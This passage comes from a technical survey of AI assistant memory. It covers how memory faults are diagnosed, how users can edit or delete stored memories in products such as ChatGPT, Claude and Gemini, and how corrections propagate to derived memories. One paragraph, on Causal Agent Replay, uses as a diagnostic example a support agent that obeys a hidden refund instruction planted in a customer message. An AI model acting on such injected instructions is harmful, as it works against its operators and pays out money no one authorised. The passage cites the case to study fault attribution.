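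The method also assumes that one fault decides the outcome. In the earlier example, where either r1 or r2 was enough to send Dana to Leeds, two operations might have failed to update them. Dana would still be sent to Leeds if only one were corrected, so no single operation would meet the definition. Deng and colleagues describe an extension to the smallest set of faults that together explain a failure, but they have not tested it.

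*EvalMem* (2026) separately checks whether the store contains the fact, whether retrieval returns it, and whether the model can answer when given the right evidence. Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, retrieval was at fault in 22.1% of all questions, storage in 7.7% and answering in 6.5%. These rates add up to 36.3%, but the systems answered only 31.9% of the questions wrongly, so some wrong answers involved faults at more than one stage.

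EvalMem also found that a diagnosis can fail because the diagnosing program searches the store poorly. An ordinary search missed 29.8% of the facts that were in the store, and each miss would make a retrieval fault look like a storage fault. Searching in several ways, and with the source evidence as well as the question, reduced the misses to 4.4%.

Finally, somebody has to add tracing statements to the memory system's code. To trace a deletion in Mem0, for example, Deng and colleagues added one statement that creates a "deleted" marker and another that links the old memory to it. They also had to decide what counts as one operation. EverMemOS searches, asks a model whether the results are sufficient, and may search again. If the model wrongly accepts poor results, either the search or the model could be the source of the error, so the researchers recorded the whole sequence as one operation.

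Nobody outside a company can add such statements to its private code. *MemDerive* (2026) instead queries the memory system about the intermediate facts behind an answer, and looks for one that is wrong even though all the facts it depends on are right. A tester could ask Dana's assistant where her office is before asking for a hotel. The tester doesn't need access to the code, but has to know the correct intermediate facts.

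### What planted errors do

*MemDoctor* studies assistants that remember images as well as text. For 467 wrong answers from one system, the researchers replaced the output of each stage with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. This traced 394 of the failures to their source, and 62% of those began before the answering stage: 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating.

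Their tests with planted errors start from a known cause. Replaying a conversation with even slightly different text can alter later outputs, so as a control they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any fact. How much the planted errors increased wrong answers depended heavily on whether the fact was also available elsewhere in memory, in another record or an attached image.

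| Planted error | Fact available elsewhere? | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | no | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Omission | yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |
| Altered fact | no | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| Altered fact | yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |

An omission therefore raised the rate of wrong answers by 59 percentage points when no other record held the fact, and by 5 when one did. A second copy helps keep the answer correct, but it also hides the fault, so the damaged record may go unnoticed until an update or deletion removes the good copy. The wrong answer would then appear long after the original mistake.

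Altered facts, which look like evidence, are also hard to diagnose. In an early version of MemDoctor, the model read the entire history of the relevant memories at once, and in 74% of its first diagnoses it attributed the failure to the answering stage. The current version works backward. For each fact needed to answer the question, the model looks in the retrieved records, then further down the search results, then in earlier versions of the records. If the fact is in none of them, the model attributes the failure to the writing stage. The model must cite the passage that supports each finding.

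This procedure doesn't use the correct answer, which makes it usable in a real assistant but limits what it can detect. Dana's request depends on where her office is. A retrieved record gives a location and the booking agrees with it, so the check would probably end there. Without feedback, MemDoctor found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with altered facts.

When the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and allowed up to five rounds, it named the right stage in 67% of 247 planted failures. Naming the right stage in any round counted as a success, and there are only four stages, so a program that named each one in turn could score higher. In normal use, without feedback, MemDoctor's repairs corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers and made 44 of the 1,244 correct ones wrong.

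### Rerunning the agent from a chosen step

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, tests a step in an agent's run by repeating it. It keeps all earlier steps unchanged, has the model make the decision again, and lets the run continue to the end. It does this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

Repeating an early step also repeats every decision after it, so a harmless step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the last step at which repeating the decision still measurably changes the outcome. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The support agent reads it, decides to pay, and then calls the refund tool. The rule selects the decision to pay, because the outcome is already settled when the agent calls the tool.

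MemTrace searches for the earliest fault, and Shah's rule searches for the last step at which the outcome could still be avoided, so they can select different steps. If Dana's current conversation also mentioned Bristol, the assistant might book the right city in some reruns of o6. Shah's rule would then select o6, while MemTrace would select o4.

Repeating a step also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. The version of Mem0 that Deng and colleagues tested had instructions to store only facts from the user's messages, so it would leave out the assistant's recommendations in every rerun. Shah's tool can force a different action, but somebody has to supply the right one. He tested the method on small simulated runs with known causes, and in a three-step run it correctly identified the middle step as the cause. None of the tests involved a memory that had changed over many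 sessions.

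## How can a person read, correct or delete one memory?

MemTrace and similar tools are for developers who want to know which step of a system went wrong. Suppose Dana only wants to correct r1, "Dana's office is in Leeds", which is still in the store after her move. Whether she can do this depends on what the software shows her and what it does with the old text when she changes it.

### Five ways to change r1

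| Operation | What happens to r1 | What remains of the old fact |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Its text becomes "Dana's office is in Bristol" | Only message 1, if the system kept it |
| New version | Version 2 gives Bristol and becomes the current one | Version 1, in the history |
| End of validity | It keeps its text and gains an end date, 1 September; a new unit gives Bristol | r1 itself, as a fact about the past |
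| Hiding for one query | The system leaves it out of one request | r1, unchanged, for the next request |
| Hard deletion | It disappears from the store | Message 1 and any copies elsewhere |

Overwriting a memory is simple, but it can leave the memory linked to evidence that doesn't support it. Unless the software also updates the source link, r1 lists Bristol as Dana's office but links to a message in which she named Leeds. Overwriting also removes the record of her Leeds office, which the assistant would need for her June expense claim.

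A version history and an end date both preserve the old fact, but a version history records when the stored text changed, while an end date records when the fact stopped being true. Dana needs the end date, because r1 was correct until 1 September. If the assistant had misread her first message and she had never worked in Leeds, an end date would falsely record that she used to work there, so a new version would be the better edit. The software can't determine from an "edit" button alone which change she means.

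Hiding a memory is useful when it is correct but unhelpful for one request. MeClear hides individual memories, but the equivalent control in a consumer app can be much less selective. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a user can turn memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message. This hides every memory at once.

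Hard deletion suits a fact that Dana doesn't want the assistant to have at all. If Dana wants to correct the fact, somebody still has to add Bristol after the deletion.

### When a model chooses the edit

Dana may never open a settings page and may just mention that she has moved, leaving a language model to decide how to change her stored memories. In Mem0's 2025 design, the model compared each new fact with the most similar stored ones, then chose to add it, update or delete an old memory, or change nothing. It was meant to update a memory when the new fact added detail about the same thing, and delete one that the new fact contradicted. Neither operation left an end date on r1. The model could also choose the wrong operation, as it did with Dave's two car shows. Mem0's newer design avoids the choice by only adding facts, and Zep gives the old relation an end date.

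Zep may not keep the old version of everything in its graph. *Agent Memory* cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti, the software behind the graph, keeps dated versions of relations but can overwrite an entity's attributes. If a developer had stored the office as an attribute of "Dana" instead of as a relation between Dana and Leeds, an update could erase the old value.

The same guide describes a fault that researchers found in MemClaw, their own shared memory service. MemClaw checked new memories for duplicates before checking for contradictions, so it could reject a memory that should have replaced an older one. For example, "Dana's office is in Bristol" differs from r1 by one word, so a filter like this might discard it as a duplicate and keep the old location, Leeds.

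Developers can also train a model to make these choices by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its edits lead to good results later. What the model learns to keep depends on the training tasks. If the tasks only test where Dana works now, a model that deletes the Leeds record scores as well as one that adds an end date to it.

### Files with a version history

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the clearest product example of separate edit operations, a beta memory feature for developers whose agents run on the company's Managed Agents service. Each memory is a text document in a folder, with its own path and identifier. The agent reads and writes it with ordinary file tools, and a person can open and edit it through a web console or an API.

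Every change adds a version to the history. If r1 had its own document, the history might look like this after a support worker corrected it:

| Version | Operation | Content | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | created | Dana's office is in Leeds | an agent session, 2 March |
| 2 | modified | Dana's office is in Bristol | the support worker, 11 September |

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author that a version can have: a session, a human user, a service account or an API key (the credential a program uses to connect). When the agent makes a change, the entry identifies the session but not the person who started it. To find the message behind version 1, a reviewer would have to read the session.

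There is no restore command, so the support worker would read version 1 and write its text back. This creates version 3, so the reversal also appears in the history. An edit can include the hash of the text that the worker read. If the agent has since changed the document, the hashes don't match and the service rejects the edit, so the worker can't accidentally erase the agent's change.

Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days, and keeps recent versions longer if the memory is still in use. If a fault surfaces months after a memory is deleted, the evidence may already be gone unless the developer has exported the history.

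Deleting a memory leaves its old versions in the history. To remove their content, a developer has to redact them, which blanks the text, path, size and hash but keeps the record of who made the change and when, much like the tombstones in Infantado and Leroux's draft. A developer can't redact the current version of a live memory without first replacing or deleting it. The transcript of the session in which Dana mentioned Leeds is a separate record, which stays until someone deletes it.

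Developers can get a similar history for ordinary files by keeping them in Git, as HoMe does. Dana's correction would appear as one line removed and one added:

> − Dana's office is in Leeds.
>
> + Dana's office is in Bristol.

A colleague can review a change like this before the agent uses it. *Agent Memory* adds that files don't tie the memory to one company's model. But Git keeps the removed line in its history. Erasing it completely means rewriting that history, which is a nuisance when several people share the files.

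How precisely a person can edit memory depends on how much each file holds. A file that holds one fact is a memory unit in the sense used here. If one file holds everything about Dana, its path doesn't identify the sentence about Leeds, and the agent can rewrite the rest of the file while changing that sentence. Git would at least show which lines changed.

The guide also recommends keeping instructions that people have approved separate from the agent's own notes. A developer can enforce this in Anthropic's service by attaching the instructions as a read-only store and the notes as a writable one. The file system then rejects any attempt by the agent to change the instructions. When the service condenses a cluttered store, it writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a person can compare the two before switching.

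### Lists and summaries in consumer apps

Most people who use an assistant see a settings page with either a list of memories or a summary, not a version history like this.

ChatGPT has two memory designs. The older one is a list of saved memories, which a user can edit or delete one at a time. On some plans, the user can also search the list and see earlier versions. The newer one, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* calls improved memory, continually updates a broader summary. The user can type a correction or highlight a passage to correct. Where both designs are available, the user can switch between them.

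OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the new design, explains that saved memories tend to go stale. A background process now rereads past chats and revises stored memories, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company as saying that users also had to keep the old list up to date themselves and that its entries could contradict one another. Dana's list, for example, might keep both Leeds and Bristol until she noticed.

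OpenAI's internal tests, as Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports them, show improvement on three measures:

| Measure | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain is in staying accurate over time, which was the list's main weakness. But the 2025 system already combined the list with an earlier form of the background process, so the results don't compare a list alone with a summary. The tests also measured ChatGPT's answers, so a system could do well on them even if it made one wrong detail hard for a user to fix.

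Two months later, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Claude's memory had been a single summary that the system rebuilt every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes its replacement, a list of short files, one per topic, which Claude adds to during a chat. Users can read, edit or delete each file.

*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary page that sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit or remove details and see a history of changes. Google's support page limits the feature to adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that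 Google is also testing a separate page for things users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember. That page was not fully working in October.

With a list, Dana can easily find the line about Leeds, change it and see that nothing else has changed. She might miss r2, "Dana commutes to Leeds by train", if it is 40 lines further down. A summary would probably put her office and her commute in the same sentence, so she would notice both. But a model may rewrite the whole passage when she corrects the office, so she has to check that it hasn't changed her commute as well. Claude's topic files are a compromise. They keep related facts together, and an edit to one file can't change the rest of the memory.

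Exact wording matters most when the memory is an instruction. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says the saved list had served as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change to a summary disruptive. The objection is sound, because a paraphrase of "always choose a cancellable rate" could lose the "always". A summary is better suited to background facts such as a planned trip, which nobody wants to edit by hand once the trip is over. There is therefore good reason to offer both an exact list of what the user asked the system to remember and a summary of what it picked up. Google's test suggests it may be moving toward this design.

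### How people react to what they read

Reading a memory can also upset the person it describes. In *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early memory feature in Microsoft's Bing. The team had planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Marking such an entry as an inference and linking it to the messages it came from would give the user something specific to dispute, though the entry might still upset them.

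Hiding the profile left users unable to correct it. Willison, a software developer, by contrast wants to know as much as possible about what goes into the model's input, so that he can predict its effect on the answer. He also worried that memory would carry details of a failed coding attempt into a new chat. Parakhin's users and Willison may be different kinds of reader, and neither anecdote shows how many people would open a memory page or understand it.

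### Finding the memory behind a reply

Dana is more likely to notice a wrong booking than a wrong line in her settings. ChatGPT's Sources panel can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed to a reply. Depending on the source, the user can open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. If Dana's assistant had such a panel, she might trace the Leeds hotel to r1 in a few clicks.

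She can't conclude much if r1 is missing from the panel, because OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. The memory summary can also leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A memory could therefore affect a booking without appearing in either place. In an older help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Google warns of the opposite error, that Gemini may occasionally display its "Your saved info" label incorrectly.

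VentureBeat raises a further problem for companies that already log what their agents retrieve. Sources gives them a second, partial account of the same reply, which could conflict with the log. The article recommends deciding in advance which record to trust. It doesn't report an actual conflict, but the advice is sensible because a log of the model's input at least records everything the model received.

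Asking the assistant directly is even less reliable. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found that asking Gemini what it remembered gave inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers. Anthropic's tool for importing memories from other assistants still uses this method. The tool is a prompt, reproduced by Willison, that tells the other assistant to list every memory word for word and then confirm that the list is complete. The same model produces both the list and the confirmation, so the confirmation is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

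### Removing a fact completely

Deleting a memory and deleting the information are different things in all of these products.

| Action | What can remain |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: choose "Don't mention this again" | The original source, and some references to it |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Past chats that mention the fact, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Claude: delete a chat | Memories made from it |
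| Gemini: delete a chat | A copy for up to three years, if human reviewers have read the chat |
| Anthropic's hosted agents: delete a memory | Its earlier versions |

To remove her Leeds office from ChatGPT, Dana would have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, then delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones. She would also have to check her uploaded files and disconnect any app that contains the address, such as an email account. If she misses one of these, the information can return. For example, OpenAI notes that if a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

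Claude's new topic files let users make exact edits to memories, but a memory stays when the user deletes the chat it came from. Under the old design, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's memory summary within a day, according to Anthropic's August 2026 help page. A system that kept a link from each memory to its source chat could offer both exact edits and clean-up, by showing Dana which memories came from a chat before she deletes it.

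If an organisation turns Claude's memory off, its members' existing memories remain, but members can't view or delete them until someone turns memory back on. Anthropic also doesn't log the edits that individual members make, so an administrator investigating a bad answer couldn't check the audit log to see whether somebody had changed a memory. If an organisation limits how long it keeps chats, Claude can delete memories that haven't been updated within that period, which could include facts that are still true and never needed updating.

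Ellis asked Gemini to "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Afterwards Gemini couldn't answer how many cats Ellis had, but it still remembered that Ellis had changed the memory summary regarding cats. This was a single test, and the leftover was harmless. A similar trace of a medical condition could do more harm, because the topic may be as private as the deleted detail. To clear everything, Ellis advises turning memory off, deleting the chats and turning off Keep Activity, the setting that saves them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that deleting a chat doesn't delete any copy that human reviewers have read, though reviewers see chats without the user's account attached.

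Forgetting on request is also difficult for research systems. *Agent Memory* describes GateMem, a test with 91 scenarios set in clinics, offices, schools and homes. It checks whether a memory system stays useful, enforces limits on who may see what, and forgets what it should. No approach tested did well on all three.

Even if Dana managed to remove r1 and every message that mentions her Leeds office, the assistant would still have r6, the procedure that starts each hotel search within ten minutes' walk of Leeds station.

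## What happens to conclusions drawn from a memory that is corrected?

Suppose the assistant did correct r1 when Dana told it about her move on 10 September, so its store now lists Bristol as her office. A week later, she asks for a hotel for a late night at work. The assistant follows r6, its booking procedure, and looks near Leeds station. Correcting r1 didn't change r6 or r3, the inference r6 is based on. Neither record contradicts the new r1, because a hotel preference contains no information about where she works.

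Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured how often this kind of gap misleads an agent. In their simulated histories, an agent verifies software packages and similar items and stores each verdict, which is true at the time. An item passes only if everything it depends on passes. Many sessions later, a user mentions, say, a revoked signing key, without naming the packages that rely on it. When its memory stored facts without links between them, the agent went on to publish 62% of the items that a failure elsewhere had made unsafe. The rate was 55% for items that depended directly on the failed one and 71% for items three or more steps away.

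Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system addressed this problem in 1979. It records a justification for each belief and withdraws the belief if the justification fails. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on changing beliefs, discusses it alongside Johan de Kleer's 1986 version, which could reason with several sets of assumptions at once. Database researchers study a similar problem, which they call provenance. They trace which stored results depend on a given entry and so need recalculating when it changes. These older systems start with explicit dependencies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, point out that an agent's memories are in ordinary language, so a model has to judge how new evidence bears on them. They also note that an outdated memory is still the right answer to a question about the past.

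Existing products do little to update conclusions drawn from a memory that is later corrected. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) found no database that re-evaluates dependent facts when one fact changes. Zep comes closest among the memory systems in that comparison, but it invalidates one relation at a time. It could mark "Dana works in Leeds" as ended and leave unchanged a hotel preference inferred from it.

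### Withdrawing the whole cascade first

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of link between memories. An influence link records that the agent used one memory to make another. A semantic link, like those in A-MEM, records only that two memories are related. The method uses semantic links to search and influence links to decide what a correction affects.

If F is the set of memories that have changed, the cascade C(F) is F plus everything that a program can reach from it along influence links. When Dana's office changes, F is r1 and the cascade is r1, r3 and r6. The repair then runs as follows:

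1. MemoRepair withdraws all three memories, so the agent can no longer retrieve them. The corrected r1 takes the place of the old one.
2. It decides how it could rebuild each derived memory. It can rerun a calculation, have a model rewrite the text from sources that are still valid, retrain a learned skill, or give up and remove the memory.
3. It chooses which of the possible repairs are worth their cost.
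4. It carries them out in order, r3 before r6, and tests each result.
5. It returns a memory to service only if the new version passes its tests and every rebuilt memory that it needed has passed too.

Withdrawing memories before repairing them leaves the assistant with no procedure to follow if Dana asks for a hotel during the repair, so it must ask her what she wants. Zhao and colleagues found that skipping the withdrawal cut repair time by about half, but the agent could then use any memory in the cascade until the repair ended.

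The outcome also depends on what goes into F. Dana's message about the train is separate from her message about the office, so no influence link joins r2 to r1. MemoRepair starts from a known change and doesn't look for others, so it will treat r2 as sound evidence unless something marks that record as out of date too. A model rewriting r3 would then work from an office in Bristol and a train to Leeds.

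The tests in step 4 depend on the kind of memory. For a rewritten procedure, one test checks the format and another checks whether the agent can still do its tasks. A version of r6 that still said "Leeds" would pass the format test because it has the right three steps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the format test alone let through 88.6% of the faulty rebuilds, and the task test alone let through 29.8%. The full set of tests let through none, though a memory that passes every test can still be wrong in an untested situation.

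*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) notes that requiring every ancestor of a memory to pass its checks prevents one kind of damage but can withhold useful updates whose support is still unconfirmed. It recommends keeping a list of failed checks to revisit in the next revision.

### Choosing which memories to rebuild

For each derived memory i that MemoRepair might rebuild, let xᵢ be 1 if it does so and 0 if it doesn't. The memory has a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and λ sets how heavily cost counts against value. MemoRepair chooses the xᵢ that maximise:

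Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

The selection can't include a repair that is impossible to carry out. If rebuilding i requires a new version of j, selecting i also requires selecting j (xᵢ ≤ xⱼ).

The main experiments use λ = 0.3. Suppose r3 and r6 each have cost 1, and r3 has value 0.2, because the assistant rarely uses the bare preference, while r6 has value 1.0. After subtracting 0.3 (λ times cost) from each, r3 has a net value of −0.1 and r6 has a net value of 0.7.

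| Memories to rebuild | Allowed? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| neither | yes | 0 |
| r3 only | yes | −0.1 |
| r6 only | no, because r6 needs r3 | – |
| r3 and r6 | yes | 0.6 |

MemoRepair rebuilds both r3 and r6. It would not rebuild r3 alone, which has a net value of −0.10, but r6's net value is high enough to outweigh that. If r6 had a value of only 0.35, its net value would be 0.05, the total for both would be −0.05, and both memories would stay withdrawn.

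Two memories give four combinations to compare, but 40 give about a trillion. Zhao and colleagues avoid listing them by turning the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the connections with the lowest total strength that, when cut, separate a network's starting point from its end point. In Dana's case, a connection of strength 0.7 runs from the starting point to r6, one that can't be cut runs from r6 to r3, and one of strength 0.1 runs from r3 to the end point. Cutting the first would mean giving up r6, and cutting the last means accepting the loss on r3. The last is weaker, so it is the one cut, and both memories stay in the plan.

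MemoRepair finds the best set of repairs for the given values and costs, but somebody has to supply those numbers. It beat a simpler rule that takes the repairs with the best ratio of value to cost. After deletions on ToolBench, a collection of tasks in which agents call software tools, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the repair candidates, while the simpler rule restored 20.3% at a higher cost.

### How much MemoRepair can restore

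Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems with the same deletions, corrections and software interface changes. The systems, which included Mem0, Zep, A-MEM and TierMem, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected memories available for use. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of the agents' later actions used outdated information.

MemoRepair left 0% in service. This follows from its rules rather than from the experiment, because if the links are complete, it withdraws everything in the cascade. Deleting the whole cascade and rebuilding nothing also scores 0%, so the informative result is how much MemoRepair could rebuild. The second table covers MemoryArena, whose tasks are longer and run over several sessions.

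| Event | ToolBench | ToolBench, every repair attempted | MemoryArena | MemoryArena, every repair attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| Change of interface | 36.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

MemoRepair restored 91% to 94% of the memories that could be restored, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But most affected memories did not return, because fewer than half could ever be restored. The percentages also exclude memories that MemoRepair had already selected for removal.

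The 5.1% after deletions on MemoryArena is low because most derived memories there needed the deleted one as an input. That may be the right outcome. If Dana deletes the memory of her office and gives no new one, the assistant has no basis for inferring a preferred station, and an invented replacement for r3 would be worse than none. Corrections allow more repairs because they supply new information.

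Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, but they calculate it from how many of the memories behind each task were missing or outdated, not from how often the agents completed their tasks.

Some of the affected memories in these tests were skills trained into a small add-on to a model's weights. Withdrawing outdated text from the memory store left such a skill almost unchanged. Retraining the skill without withdrawing the text suppressed most of the outdated information in the skill, but 83.4% of actions still relied on outdated information because the agent could read it in the store. Doing both reduced that figure to zero.

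### Inferring links that nobody recorded

Many stores have no influence links. StateGraph, from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, tries to work them out from the conversation. (Yiqi Wang is the first author of this paper, of the two papers by Wang and colleagues above and of the one on rollback below, so much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups.)

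StateGraph first looks for pairs of memories that might depend on each other, using clues such as a shared task, a tool call that took one memory as input and produced the other, or a word like "because". It can also pair memories because they are similar, but similarity can't establish a dependence. StateGraph then uses a language model to assess whether the second memory in each pair would still hold if the first stopped being true and all the other evidence stayed the same.

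| Answer | Link | If the first memory later fails |
|---|---|---|
| No | strict | The second becomes stale, unless other current evidence supports it |
| Unclear, or yes because of other evidence already present | weak | The second becomes uncertain, unless other current evidence supports it |
| Yes, it never depended on the first | none | Nothing changes |

The link from r3 to r6 is strict because nothing else justifies searching near Leeds station. The exception for other evidence would apply if Dana had said in August that she likes staying there because her sister lives nearby. Her preference would then still hold after the move, and marking r3 stale would be a mistake.

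In one of Wang and colleagues' test cases, a user changes a parcel's delivery address. The old address had determined the courier label, the label had determined an estimate of Thursday delivery, and an email announcing Thursday delivery was waiting to go out. StateGraph marked all three as stale and blocked the email. It left alone the order's gift note, which didn't depend on the address.

These rules may fail on Dana's memories. Without r1, r2 still suggests that she travels to Leeds, and without r2, r1 still places her office there, so a model could reasonably label both links to r3 as weak. When both premises fail, r3 becomes uncertain, but StateGraph passes changes on only through strict links, so the booking procedure r6 would stay in use. Leave-one-out removal failed on the same two memories for a similar reason.

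### How well StateGraph works

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves, including 17 with memories that a crude system would wrongly withdraw. The scores below combine how many of the affected memories a system found with how many of the memories it marked were really affected. Depth is the number of links between the changed memory and the furthest affected one.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more | Tokens per case |
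|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 12,500 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 90,600 |
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 34,400 |
| Model rereads the whole history | 64.2 | 43.1 | 25.7 | 7,500 |
| Search by similarity | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 3,500 |

Wang and colleagues compared StateGraph with their own reimplementation of CUPMem, an earlier system that also searches for memories a change may affect. StateGraph led by 6.9 points at depth 1 and by 26.0 points at depth 3 or more, though the larger figure comes from only ten cases. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and didn't record how many times they ran each system. StateGraph took 92 seconds per case, about twice as long as a similarity search, while CUPMem took 341 seconds.

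The hypothetical question seems to help StateGraph avoid withdrawing valid memories. StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2% of them with the question in place. That share rose to 19.0% when the researchers removed the question and let changes spread along every candidate link, and to 25.0% when they marked every memory in reach as stale.

StateGraph was less successful at recovering the links themselves. Only 62.5% of the true links became candidates, and the final set of links scored 61.7 on a scale that again combines completeness and accuracy. The scores for affected memories are higher because a wrong link does no harm unless it changes a memory's status. If the missing links were spread evenly, a chain of three links would be complete only about a quarter of the time (0.625³ ≈ 0.24), so the missing links presumably led mostly to memories that stayed valid anyway. The same model also proposed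 the links, checked them and looked for other evidence, so it could repeat a misunderstanding at every stage.

People find these judgements hard too. The annotators of Wang and colleagues' cases agreed only moderately on the type of dependence (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). People who checked the questions in *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long records, flagged 13.2% as ambiguous, and most of those involved cascades or hypothetical changes.

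### What a missing link costs

MemoRepair's guarantee requires every link, and StateGraph's inference recovers only some of them. Zhao and colleagues measured what happens in between by deleting links at random:

| Links deleted | Affected memories left in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A missing link hides every memory beyond it in the chain. The figures are roughly what you would expect if each affected memory depended on about 19 intact links, since 0.99¹⁹ is about 0.83. The damage should therefore be much smaller in a store with short chains. For example, Dana's r6 is two links from r1, so losing 1% of links at random would hide it about 2% of the time.

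Wang and colleagues tested Tether, the method in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, on shorter chains, where the harm was close to proportional to the share of links deleted. When they deleted 5% of Tether's links, the agent published 5.8% of the items that a failure elsewhere had made unsafe. When they deleted 20%, it published 21.2%.

Tether also avoids much of the guesswork by recording a link when the agent reaches a conclusion. The reasons are usually in the model's input then, but may no longer be there when one of them fails. Each stored verdict lists the exact versions of the items it relied on. Before the agent reads a verdict, a program follows those links through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed, the program marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent checks the item again. Dana's assistant has no tool for verifying hotel preferences, but it could ask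 her.

When users stated the dependencies in the same session as the check, Tether recorded 99.8% of the links. The agent published 0.3% of the unsafe items downstream of a failure, compared with 62% without links, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. When the dependencies came up one verification session earlier, Tether recorded 84.0% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of these items. When they came up two sessions later, the figures were 65.8% and 22.1%. Nearly all the errors came from gaps in the record. The agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

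People often give the reason for a preference some time after stating it. Dana might explain in May that she stays near the station only because her office is next door, and the assistant would then have to attach that reason to the preference it stored in March.

Weaker models record less. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the memories, the agent published 30% of the unsafe items even when users stated dependencies and checks together. About half of these errors came from missing links and the other half from failures the model never recorded.

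Even if a memory cites every record it was based on, it can't cite later records that may change it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, studied memories that a model calculates from a user's records, such as a list of important contacts, where "important" means having had a certain number of meetings in recent weeks. The list can cite the meetings behind it, but not a later meeting that may add a person to it. Links based on citations missed 16.9% of the changed memories after ordinary updates and 32.4% after the user changed a definition.

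Linking the list to the whole calendar instead of to particular meetings solves this but causes many false alarms. In the same study, such broad links missed at most 0.6% of the changes but marked over 99% of the unchanged memories for rebuilding. Tether's tests suggest a similar tradeoff. Treating every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure was as safe as following the links but required 32% more checks. When dependencies and checks came in separate sessions, this cruder rule was safer than following the links. A store with unreliable links may therefore do better to withdraw more conclusions than necessary.

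Using a model to look for missing dependencies helps but does not guarantee that it will find them all. *TRACE* (2026), a method for groups of agents, proposes a broad set of possible dependencies, then checks each against the original messages. The paper states that the method may still miss some.

Correct links may also make little difference to ordinary questions. In PACMI's test of 300 questions, which used human-annotated links, switching off the cascade raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was far larger in Tether's tests, where the agent acted directly on the derived memory.

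### Noticing a change and working out the new answer

A system can find every memory affected by a correction and still update it incorrectly. Xu and colleagues scored finding and updating separately. They changed some of a user's definitions, such as how many meetings make a contact important, and checked the memories whose correct value changed as a result. Afterwards, 7.5% of these memories were right in a system that never detected the changes, compared with 6.7% in one that detected nearly every change and had the model work out the value again.

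The four open-weight models in the study recalculated at most 25% of such values correctly, while a program that applied the definition exactly got at least 91% right. The models did much better on facts that they could read from a single record, such as Dana's office, so the difficulty lay in counting and filtering many records. Finding "the hotels Dana uses most" would need a count.

Having the model write a short program for each definition and running it on the stored records closed most of the gap. Another solution was to use a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 91.8% when it could read all the relevant records, though one recalculation could take more than 44,000 tokens. After deletions, the programs sometimes returned values for records that no longer existed.

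This limits what withdrawing a cascade can achieve by itself. MemoRepair reruns a calculation where it can and asks a model to rewrite the rest. An error is likely to return in the rewritten text, in different words.

### Actions the agent has already taken

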